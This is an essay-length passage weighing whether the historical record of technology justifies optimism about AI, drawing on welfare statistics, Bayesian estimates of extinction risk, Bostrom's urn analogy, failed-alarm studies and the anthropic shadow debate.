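We can compare places that have access to much the same knowledge. A child born in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in Norway, although doctors in both countries know how to prevent malaria and treat diarrhoea. Rwanda trained 58,000 community health workers, four in every village, and its child mortality fell from 184 to 38 per 1,000 births between 2000 and the latest count. Parrou and Kraus call this the largest absolute reduction on record. The health workers would have achieved far less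 without vaccines and drugs that other people had invented.

Famine is an even clearer case, because better seeds and fertiliser have made it easier to avoid, but a government can still cause it. Between 1959 and 1961 perhaps 30 million people starved in China, even though farmers knew more about growing food than ever before. They starved mainly because the government took grain from the villages and punished officials who reported the truth. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine.

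Danaher calls the general form of this objection the insufficiency critique. Technologies don't appear by themselves, and people can use many of them for good or ill, so a large supply of inventions is no reason for optimism. Danaher accepts this. He thinks a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn those into something real. At present, markets select profitable ideas, democracies popular ones, scientists ones that replicate, and regulators ones that comply with the rules. None selects specifically for what makes the world better. He replies to the critics that ideas are useless until someone builds something (Leonardo's helicopter design never flew), so optimism has to depend on both institutions and machines. This is a reasonable reply, but it implies that technology's good record is partly due to institutions, which a new technology may lack.

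### British wages

The early Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of invention that brought workers little benefit. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. In the 1840s life expectancy in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30, roughly ten or more years below the national average. The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

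Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimated that wages began to grow earlier than Allen's figures suggest, and such estimates depend heavily on how one measures the prices that workers paid. But few would now claim that ordinary families shared fully in the gains of the first fifty years, and a weaver who was 20 in 1790 could have lived a long life without seeing much of them.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made this delay central to their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They argue that new technology raises wages only when it makes additional workers useful to employers, rather than merely replacing people, and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the profits. In their account, Britain met these conditions only later in the nineteenth century. Railways and new industries created new kinds of work, while trade unions, factory laws and wider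 voting rights gave workers more power.

The timing makes it hard to explain wage growth by political struggle alone. Wages were already growing faster in the 1840s and 1850s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or 1884, and unions of unskilled workers were weak until the end of the 1880s. Cheaper imported food and higher demand for labour probably explain much of the growth. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is more persuasive about hours, child labour and sanitation, where Parliament had to pass laws against the wishes of many employers and ratepayers.

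Optimists can rightly point out that wages caught up in the end, which is a good reason not to judge a technology by its first decade. It is a weaker reason to leave the next technology alone, because the Victorians campaigned for the benefits while they waited.

### The harms

Pinker and Tupy admit that people are not solving environmental problems quickly enough, but an account of the historical record also needs to include the technologies that killed large numbers of people.

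In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several doctors warned at once that it would poison the public, and they were right. Drivers nevertheless used leaded petrol for almost a century, until Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Michael McFarland and two colleagues calculated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

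The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. The cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so a builder judging asbestos in 1935 would have counted the fires it prevented but almost none of the deaths it would later cause.

Fossil fuels powered most of the growth in the table above. Burning them has also raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since pre-industrial times and warmed the planet by more than 1.2°C. Most of the damage from that warming is still to come, but air pollution from fossil fuels already causes about 5 million deaths a year, according to a 2023 estimate by Jos Lelieveld and colleagues.

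Industrial weapons are harder to score. The two world wars killed roughly 70 to 100 million people, but many died of hunger, disease or a rifle shot at close range, so not every death can be blamed on new weapons. Pinker and Tupy note that homicide in Europe fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to about 1 today. But when Karnofsky added wars and atrocities to everyday violence, he found it unclear whether violent death had become rarer over the last few centuries. Nuclear weapons have killed fewer people than conventional bombs, and several near misses suggest that this was partly luck.

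These are terrible numbers, but they are small compared with the gains in child survival. About 132 million children are born each year. If more than two in five died before the age of five, as in 1800, at least 53 million would die every year instead of 4.9 million. Leaded petrol at its worst, asbestos and fossil-fuel smoke together account for 6 to 7 million deaths a year. The people who died from air pollution were also mostly old, whereas a child who survives infancy usually has more than sixty years ahead. The calculation is crude, since couples would have different numbers of children if so many died, and it leaves out future warming. But there would have to be many more harms to cancel the improvement for human beings.

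Danaher discusses the related objection that the gains are unsustainable because they depend on resources that will run out. Optimists reply that advances in technology let people do more with less. Danaher's example is the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. Critics answer that total resource use is what matters. A can that weighs less than a sixth as much saves no aluminium if people buy seven times as many cans, and global carbon emissions have kept rising even though each unit of output now requires less carbon.

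### A rising average is not a success rate

The figures so far describe how the average person fared under the combined effects of thousands of technologies, laws, medicines and wars. They don't show that most important technologies proved beneficial, which is the claim in the simple argument from history.

A few successes could produce the whole trend. Imagine 100 inventions, of which 5 add 100 units of welfare each and the other 95 subtract 2 each. Together they add 310 units, although 95 percent of them do harm. Nobody thinks the real proportion is that bad, but clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and artificial fertiliser contributed so much that average welfare would probably have risen even if a large share of other inventions had been useless or mildly harmful.

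Pinker and Karnofsky organise their evidence by kinds of welfare, such as health or literacy, rather than by invention. Neither counts how many technologies succeeded and how many failed, so an optimist who claims that nineteen technologies in twenty turn out well can't cite them for that figure.

The European Environment Agency published something closer to a count in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had reacted to a false alarm, and concluded that only four clearly were. In many of the others, the danger was real or the evidence was still unsettled. This counts against the view that past fears were mostly unfounded, but it doesn't give a success rate for technology, because Hansen and Tickner looked only at cases where somebody had already raised an alarm.

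A proper count would also have to define what counts as one technology. In the early twentieth century, the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser made by his process now grows the food for nearly half of humanity. During the First World War, Germany also used the process to make explosives after the Allied blockade cut off its supply of natural nitrates. Someone could score this history as one enormous success with a bad side effect, or as one success and one failure. The success rate would be 100 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

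### Whose welfare counts

The figures for child survival, poverty and life expectancy cover only humans. Karnofsky twice warns that the equivalent chart for animals would look very different, and he considers factory farming a "massive negative development".

Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly 75 billion of them chickens. A chicken raised for meat on an industrial farm lives for about six weeks, so these birds live a total of about 8.7 billion chicken-years each year. The laying hens, about 8 billion of which are alive at any one time, add another 8 billion. That makes about two chicken-years for every person, without counting pigs, or farmed fish, which people kill in even larger numbers.

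Most of these birds live in crowded sheds, and breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Suppose a year of this harms a chicken as much as living a year now rather than in 1800 benefits a person. Then the total harm to chickens is twice the total benefit to people, and modern technology has made the world worse. If a chicken's suffering counts for half as much, the harm equals the benefit, and if it counts for a hundredth as much, the harm cancels 2 percent of the benefit.

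Scientists can study whether chickens feel pain and how badly, but their results will not settle how much weight to give a hen's misery relative to a child's schooling. Someone who sets that weight at zero has also made a value judgement, and someone who leaves animals out of the chart has in effect set it at zero.

Population growth raises a similar problem. The first farmers may have lived worse lives than the hunter-gatherers before them, but farming allowed many more people to exist. The human population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 10 million by 7,000 BCE. If quality of life is all that matters, farming was a mistake for thousands of years. Someone who thinks it is good in itself for more people to live lives worth living may call it a success from the start.

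### Winners, losers and happiness

An average can also hide large losses for some people. Britain had over 200,000 handloom weavers around 1820. Competition from power looms eventually cut their pay by more than half, while millions of people got cheaper cloth. Economists sometimes call such a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The weavers received no such compensation, and many spent the rest of their lives in poverty.

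The cotton gin is a worse case. In 1794 Eli Whitney patented his machine for separating cotton fibres from seeds, and it made cotton highly profitable across the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Other causes contributed, but planters' demand for labour in the cotton fields was among the most important. A utilitarian would weigh this harm against the benefits of cheap cotton clothes, but many other people would refuse to, because they think no such benefit can make up for enslaving someone.

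The record can also be scored by health or by happiness. Karnofsky looked at both, and his results for health are much better. He found that European life satisfaction had risen since 1973, when his data begin. Suicide rates had hardly changed overall since 1950, and he saw no clear trend in depression or anxiety since 1990. Deaths from drug use had gone up. He had no good long-run data on whether people find their jobs satisfying or their lives meaningful. He guesses that both have improved, because people have more choice, but calls his impressions unreliable.

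Some philosophers doubt that happiness can rise for long. Danaher calls this the treadmill critique and attributes the best recent version to Nicholas Agar. People who get a better phone or a bigger house soon get used to it and want something better. If whole societies do this, technology may leave them no happier than before. Danaher replies that the treadmill affects only some values. A child who survives measles, for example, still benefits from being alive after getting used to it.

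### When the choice of measure stops mattering

These disagreements are versions of what Danaher calls the values critique. An optimist says that life is good because people have higher incomes and more choices. A critic answers that a simple life is better, and the optimist's statistics cannot refute this view.

Danaher offers the optimist a response he calls "pluralistic overwhelm", which is to show improvement on a long list of measures instead of defending one. If health, wealth, literacy, safety and freedom have all improved, then any weighted average of them with no negative weights has improved too. The critic therefore doesn't have to agree with the optimist about what matters most, which is why Pinker's long list of charts is more convincing than any single chart in it.

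An overwhelm, which argues for optimism from a long list of improvements, is strongest when there are no exceptions. Once a single measure gets worse, a person who cares enough about that measure can reject the conclusion. Danaher writes that a successful overwhelm leaves the critic to choose between accepting optimism and denying that anything has value. But a critic who values something the list leaves out, such as the welfare of animals, can reject optimism without being a nihilist. The list also favours whatever statisticians have collected, and it may count one improvement several times, since a fall in child deaths also raises life expectancy. *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* likewise finds that well-being was awful until the Industrial Revolution and then improved enormously, but admits that the choice of measures is "obviously questionable".

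Some conclusions hold up under any reasonable scoring. A newborn today has a far better chance of surviving, eating enough and learning to read than one born in 1800. An animal advocate who opposes factory farms can accept that, and so can a critic who thinks modern people are lonely. People with different values can also agree that the improvement is recent, that it needed nurses and laws as well as inventions, and that some profitable products killed people for decades before governments banned them.

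The claim that technology has made the world better is less secure. It is very well supported for the average person's health and material living standards over the last two hundred years. If it includes animals, its truth depends on how much their suffering counts. The charts in *Enlightenment Now*, even if they are all accurate, don't show what share of new technologies turn out badly, let alone how likely one of them is to end the human race.

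## From no past extinction to a probability

No technology has wiped out humanity. People who disagree about almost everything else in the historical record agree on this, and they can do so without settling value questions such as how much a chicken's suffering counts. An optimist could stop trying to estimate a general success rate for technology and ask only how likely the next technology is to cause human extinction, given that none has so far.

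The observed rate of extinction is zero, but the risk may not be. A pilot who has landed safely ten times can still crash on her eleventh flight. Statisticians therefore treat the risk as unknown. Let *p* be the chance that a technology causes extinction, and suppose for now that it is the same for every technology. If *p* were 50 percent, humanity would have about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving ten technologies. If *p* were 1 percent, that chance would be about 90 percent. Ten harmless cases are therefore strong evidence against a risk of 50 percent but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent.

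### The arithmetic of a clean record

To get a single figure, a forecaster has to say how plausible she found each value of *p* before she looked at history. A common choice is a Beta distribution, a curve with two settings, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Roughly, the forecaster adds *a* imaginary catastrophes and *b* imaginary harmless cases to the real ones.

The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, sets both at one half. Many statisticians like it as a neutral starting point, because it leads to the same conclusions whether they express the risk as a probability or as odds. The calculation has four steps:

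1. Before any cases, the plausibility of each *p* is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the average risk is 50 percent.
2. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* harmless cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Multiplying the two gives a new Beta distribution, in which *a* is still ½ but *b* has risen to *n* + ½.
4. The average of this distribution is ½ divided by *n* + 1, or 1/(2*n* + 2).

Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next technology causes extinction after 10 harmless ones is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead treated every value of *p* as equally plausible, which means setting *a* and *b* to 1. The chance is then 1/(*n* + 2), nearly twice the Jeffreys figure. A forecaster more confident of safety might set *a* to 0.01 and *b* to 1.

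| Prior | No cases | 10 harmless cases | 99 harmless cases | 1,000 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Confident of safety, Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

A longer record doesn't overwhelm the prior here, though people often say that enough data will. The Jeffreys estimate is 50 times the confident one after both 10 cases and 1,000. When there have been no catastrophes, the estimate for a long record is close to *a*/*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases and *a* is a prior parameter that the forecaster made up.

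A single extinction would bring the two forecasters' estimates much closer together. If the eleventh technology had killed everyone, their estimates for the twelfth would be 12.5 and 8.4 percent, but neither forecaster would be alive to make them.

The confident prior is also a stronger opinion than it looks. Before any cases are counted, it assigns a 79 percent probability to the risk being below one in ten billion. That may be reasonable for umbrellas, and someone may have good reasons to believe it about AI, but those reasons don't come from the ten harmless cases.

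### Counting the inventions that looked dangerous

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys formula to real inventions. He wanted a starting estimate of the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He then counted them in three ways. The case counts below follow from his percentages.

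| What he counted | Cases | Risk of extinction within ten years | His upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | About 10 | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Individual threatening inventions | About 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk | 7 or 8 | 5.9% | 46.1% |

For a fifty-year period, his estimates rise slightly, to between 0.6 and 6.3 percent, presumably because some recent inventions have not existed long enough to count.

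Freitas-Groff calls his upper bounds 99th percentiles. Each is the level of risk at which humanity would have had only a 1 percent chance of avoiding extinction in every past case. If each of ten inventions had carried a 36.9 percent risk, for example, humanity would have had a 1 percent chance of surviving all ten. This calculation doesn't use a prior, so the result isn't a percentile of the posterior. The 99th percentile of the Jeffreys posterior after ten cases without an extinction is about 28 percent.

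He expects even the ordinary estimates to be too high, and suggests treating them as a rough upper bound, because the method starts from a fifty-fifty prior and leaves out everything else we know, such as that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He is surely right that the prior is too high, since hardly anyone thinks a new invention has an even chance of killing everybody until history shows otherwise. Our long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it is less reassuring about technology, because for nearly all of that time our ancestors had none that could have done it.

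Freitas-Groff also calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise that depends on subjective judgements. Another person using the same timeline would tell different stories and end up with a different list. He thought past inventions were perhaps the most obvious group to put AGI in, but gave them much less weight than some of his other comparisons, such as what happens to other species when a more intelligent one appears.

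The method works better for events that have happened before. Freitas-Groff also used it to estimate how often a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Here the formula is (½ + *k*)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of transformations so far. His ten-year estimates still range widely, from 1.4 to 19.5 percent, but they depend much less on the imaginary half a case because *k* isn't zero. He considered them fairly informative.

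### Choosing the number of cases

Freitas-Groff's highest estimate of the probability of extinction is about eleven times his lowest. He used the same prior and zero past extinctions for every estimate, so the difference comes entirely from changing *n*.

An optimist could lower the figure further by adding teaspoons, zips and bicycles to the list. Going from 10 harmless inventions to 1,000 takes the estimated risk from 4.5 percent to 0.05 percent. These additions provide no evidence about engineered viruses, because no one ever thought that a teaspoon, zip or bicycle might end the human race.

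A pessimist can do the reverse. If she counts only nuclear weapons, *n* is 1 and the Jeffreys estimate for the next technology is 25 percent. If she adds engineered pathogens, it falls to 17 percent. Her cases are more relevant than teaspoons, but with so few of them, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The forecaster who was confident of safety gets 0.3 percent from the same two cases.

A long list of past inventions gives a low estimate of extinction risk, but that estimate applies to the average invention. Limiting the list to inventions similar to AI makes it more relevant, but leaves so few cases that the estimate mainly reflects what the forecaster already believed. Finding the correct length in between requires knowing how similar two inventions must be before the safety of one is evidence about the other. Forecasters can't judge that without examining the details of each invention,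 which they were using the outside view to avoid.

The clean record still has some value as evidence. Freitas-Groff argues that an extinction probability well into the double digits would be surprising, given how many past inventions would have looked very threatening when they were new. If AI carries a 50 percent risk of extinction and ten of those inventions were equally dangerous, our chance of surviving all ten was about one in a thousand. This is a fair argument against someone who is nearly certain of doom because AI *looks* frightening. It has less force against someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than any of those inventions. Even a correct extinction probability would leave out existential catastrophes that people survive.

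### The average risk and the worst technology

Suppose that 1,000 technologies each carried a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction. The chance of surviving all of them would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Surviving them would therefore not be surprising, yet the next 1,000 technologies with the same risk would have a 63 percent chance of causing our extinction.

A long enough record of survival limits how high the average extinction risk per technology is likely to be. If each technology carried a 0.3 percent risk, humanity would survive 1,000 of them only about 5 percent of the time, so the average is probably below 0.3 percent. But a few technologies could still be very dangerous even if the average is low.

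If 999 of the 1,000 technologies were completely safe and one had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the average risk would be 0.05 percent, which is also the Jeffreys estimate after 1,000 harmless cases. Half the time, all 1,000 would prove harmless. The estimate would then be right for a technology picked at random but a thousand times too low for the dangerous one.

People single out AI when they ask about extinction because it seems unusually powerful, and an average over all technologies doesn't reflect that. An insurer who knows that one building in a thousand burns down each year still won't offer a fireworks factory the average premium.

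### Bostrom's urn

The best-known picture of this problem is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, but if we do, we can't put it back, because people can't un-invent things.

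Like the optimists, Bostrom thinks the balls drawn so far have had an overwhelmingly positive effect on humans. But he attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than wise policy, and illustrates this with the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a weapon. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Soon any science student could have destroyed a city, and some people would have done it.

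People disagree about how much luck we had with the real bomb. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of such a war was always very low.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something equally bad, so it covers events well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

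A clean record is weak evidence against this hypothesis, even when it makes the next draw look safe. Suppose the urn holds 10,000 balls, and there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them is black. We draw 1,000 at random and none is black. If there were a black ball, we would have missed it 90 percent of the time, so the chance that it exists falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. The chance that the next ball is black is about one in 19,000. An optimist can therefore be right to feel relaxed about the next invention, even though Bostrom is right to worry about the urn. As with the fireworks factory, though, that estimate applies only if we draw blind, so it would be wrong for a ball that already looks rather dark.

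### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the urn analogy. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that each white ball we take out reduces the number of black ones. Knowledge makes us more resilient, he argued, and fundamental knowledge especially can protect us against dangers we haven't discovered yet. He therefore thinks that drawing more slowly is a recipe for destruction.

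In an ordinary urn this would be a mistake, since removing a white ball leaves all the black ones inside and slightly raises their share. But inventions can change what other inventions do. A pathogen that would have devastated the world in 1900 might be manageable in a world where scientists can design vaccines in days. Earlier inventions may therefore turn a black ball gray before anyone draws it.

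But inventions can also make each other more dangerous. The published genome of a deadly virus is fairly harmless until somebody sells a cheap machine that can assemble it. Whether earlier inventions make later ones safer or more dangerous overall is an empirical question, and showing that both happen doesn't answer it. Deutsch also argued that although a few people could work on destroying civilisation, many more could work on countermeasures. That is true, but he conceded that there is a very good case that we are not doing enough to counter threats such as artificial pandemics.

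The disagreement about policy is narrower than the one about the metaphor. Bostrom also wants to promote protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks and filtering air better. Max Daniel described effective altruists as wanting to speed up protective changes and slow down risky ones. Jason Crawford replied that he sympathised with this in principle but didn't know what it would mean in practice. Citing Deutsch, he suggested that speeding up in general might be the best way to reduce even very large risks. That view is reasonable if nobody can tell in advance which inventions will protect us, but the more accurately people can tell, the less reason there is to speed up the dangerous ones as well.

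Deutsch also argues from history. He told Walker that nearly every past civilisation perished, and that a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation could have saved them all, whereas too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. But those civilisations didn't have modern science, so it could hardly have destroyed them. Only one civilisation has had it for long, and that civilisation has survived so far, so the sample size is one. Bostrom also points out that the ships and weapons Europeans invented could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

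Deutsch offered this count only as a reply to people who insist on reasoning from frequencies. He thinks we should not use base rates to estimate existential risks unless a good scientific explanation supplies the probability, as it does for asteroids from the asteroid belt. The future depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. He noted that a forecaster in 1900 could not have included nuclear power in a prediction about energy, because nobody knew that radioactivity could produce it.

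Deutsch's objection also counts against the simple argument from history, that we should expect AI to go well because most technologies have gone well.

### When danger grows with capability

All the formulas above assume that past and future technologies are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the forecast. A harmless invention from 1750 therefore counts as much as one from 2020.

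This assumption is reasonable for a coin but doubtful for technology. Before the twentieth century, no invention gave anyone a plausible way to kill every human being. Most of the cases on any long list come from that period and were too weak to cause extinction, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people build something strong enough.

Suppose that the first in a series of technologies carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and that each new one is twice as dangerous as the one before. Humanity then has a 94 percent chance of surviving the first sixteen. A forecaster who uses the Jeffreys formula lowers her estimate after each one, and she puts the risk from the seventeenth at 2.9 percent when it is actually 6.6 percent. If humanity survives until the twentieth, her estimate will have fallen to 2.5 percent while the true risk has risen to 52 percent.

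The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real risks follow such a curve. Defences might improve as fast as the dangers grow. If each technology is twice as powerful as the last but people become twice as good at containing it, the risk stays the same and the Jeffreys forecaster's method is sound. If defences improve faster than the dangers grow, as Deutsch expects, even her falling estimates may be too high.

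We would expect a clean record in any of these cases, at least for a while. Someone who thinks defences will keep ahead of AI needs evidence about those defences, such as whether engineers can detect a dangerous system before they release it and whether anyone can stop it afterwards. The number of past technologies that did not kill us cannot replace that evidence, because most of them never tested any such defence.

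## Selection effects and the safeguards behind the record

Optimists count failed warnings as well as harmless technologies. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reminded the audience that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers would be unable to breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

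Andreessen starts with the Greek myth in which the gods punish Prometheus for giving people fire. He thinks such stories teach us to fear our own inventions. He concedes that fire can burn down a city, but it also kept people warm and safe and made civilisation possible.

### The argument from failed alarms

LeCun and Andreessen seem to be arguing as follows:

1. People have usually overestimated the dangers of new technologies.
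2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the danger of AI.

Critics reply that the first premise rests on a biased sample:

1. Everything on these lists, from fire to computers, turned out safe enough for people to keep.
2. The lists leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about passenger airships.
3. So the lists show only that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that turned out safe.
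4. This applies to AI only if AI will also turn out safe, which is what LeCun and Andreessen want to prove.

The critics are right that a list of failed alarms doesn't show how often alarms fail, because fifty failed alarms could come from a total of sixty or five thousand. A pessimist could just as easily list airships, thalidomide and a few carcinogenic food additives, and conclude that AI is unsafe.

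Some of LeCun's examples don't belong on his list. The Church feared that printing would take away its control of doctrine, and it did, because Protestants used the presses to spread their ideas across Europe. The forecast was accurate, even though most people today are glad of the result.

An optimist can make a better argument from the same cases. Many technologies that are safe today were dangerous at first. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to prevent it, and vehicles now carry firewalls and extinguishers in case it happens anyway. If people usually find the faults in a technology and fix them, they may do so with AI. This argument allows that past fears were reasonable, but it depends on early failures being small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice.

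### Looking for a fair sample

To find out how often warnings are right, a researcher would list all the serious ones before knowing how they turned out, then check each one. To judge technology itself, she would also have to count the harms nobody foresaw.

The 2001 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is roughly the pessimist's counterpart to LeCun's list. It covers 14 well-known hazards and dates the first warnings to 1896 for radiation, 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The editors chose hazards that had proved real, so their cases can't show how often warnings are right. They did invite industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

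In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the Agency's second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined the 88 alleged false alarms mentioned earlier. They took most of them from a few critics of regulation. One such list, ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, includes a 1959 scare about cranberries and a 1989 scare about Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. A sample like this should contain far more false alarms than a fair one, yet Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of the 88 cases as false alarms.

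| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated in response | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The low number of false alarms is partly due to their definition. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that the danger didn't exist. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. It should count for LeCun's purposes. But even if all eleven unregulated alarms were false, real risks would still outnumber false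 alarms by 28 to 15.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the figure of four in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but objected that the paper classed many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Cox has a point, since the paper's list of real risks includes the flavouring MSG, which American food regulators consider safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

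Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest to a fair sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 book and judged them a generation later, finding 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* mentions thalidomide, DDT, oral contraceptives and the storage of radioactive waste among the cases. Lawless chose the cases because they were controversial, when many of the answers were still unknown, so this sample is much less biased than the others.

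If 58 percent of serious warnings were valid, people don't usually raise the alarm over nothing. But that figure comes from only 31 cases, all judged by one researcher. Mazur counted the cranberry scare as false, for instance, while Hansen and Tickner considered it unsettled. A valid warning can also be exaggerated, because a chemical may be harmful but much less harmful than the newspapers claimed.

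Mazur also looked for signs that a warning was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own also proved right more often than those that came amid a wave of other scares, but the amount of news coverage made no difference. Warnings about AI only partly match this pattern. Some of the most prominent come from leading researchers, but they are forecasts rather than ordinary research results, and they come amid much other alarm about AI.

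False alarms also do harm. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and a loss of credibility that makes it harder for regulators to deal with the next risk. A mistaken warning about AI may therefore make people less likely to believe a later one that is right.

### The anthropic shadow

People survived all the cases in these studies and could judge them afterwards. A record of warnings about human extinction could contain only warnings that didn't come true, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

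Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this distorts our estimates of risk. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that we couldn't observe because it would have prevented us from existing. Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

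If 1,000 planets face these odds, nothing happens on 500 of them. The volcano erupts on the other 500, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study geology, and only 50 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. A geologist who took one in eleven as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruption becomes deadlier, and if nobody can survive one, every geologist finds no past eruptions, no matter how high the risk is.

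Ćirković and his co-authors were mainly interested in natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. For these hazards, scientists can partly avoid the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. They can count the asteroids near Earth, for example, instead of relying only on its craters.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that we couldn't have observed anything else. If they are right, the fact that no technology has wiped us out is also no evidence of safety.

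Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagreed. He argued that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, regardless of whether we could have had different evidence. He imagined a Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth for many generations. Her life doesn't depend on our volcanoes, so she could have seen everyone here die. When she sees life on Earth survive, she can reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should conclude the same.

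The factor of 5.5 applies when people already know the risk and want to estimate how many eruptions to expect in their past, but geologists know roughly how many eruptions there were and want to estimate the risk. Suppose they find eruptions in 2 of the last 22 periods. That history is about 5,000 times as likely if the risk is one in eleven as if it is one in two. The chance of surviving both eruptions is 1 percent either way, so it cancels out.

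Thomas also explained when survivorship bias does matter. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, she learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If she had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a great deal. LeCun's list is like the first study because he picked the technologies after they had turned out well, while humanity's survival is more like the second.

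Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. His reply is still convincing, and it restores some of the optimists' evidence, but a short clean record can't rule out a small risk.

### Nuclear near misses

A nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to write its history, so the anthropic shadow can't explain why there hasn't been one, though luck may be part of the reason.

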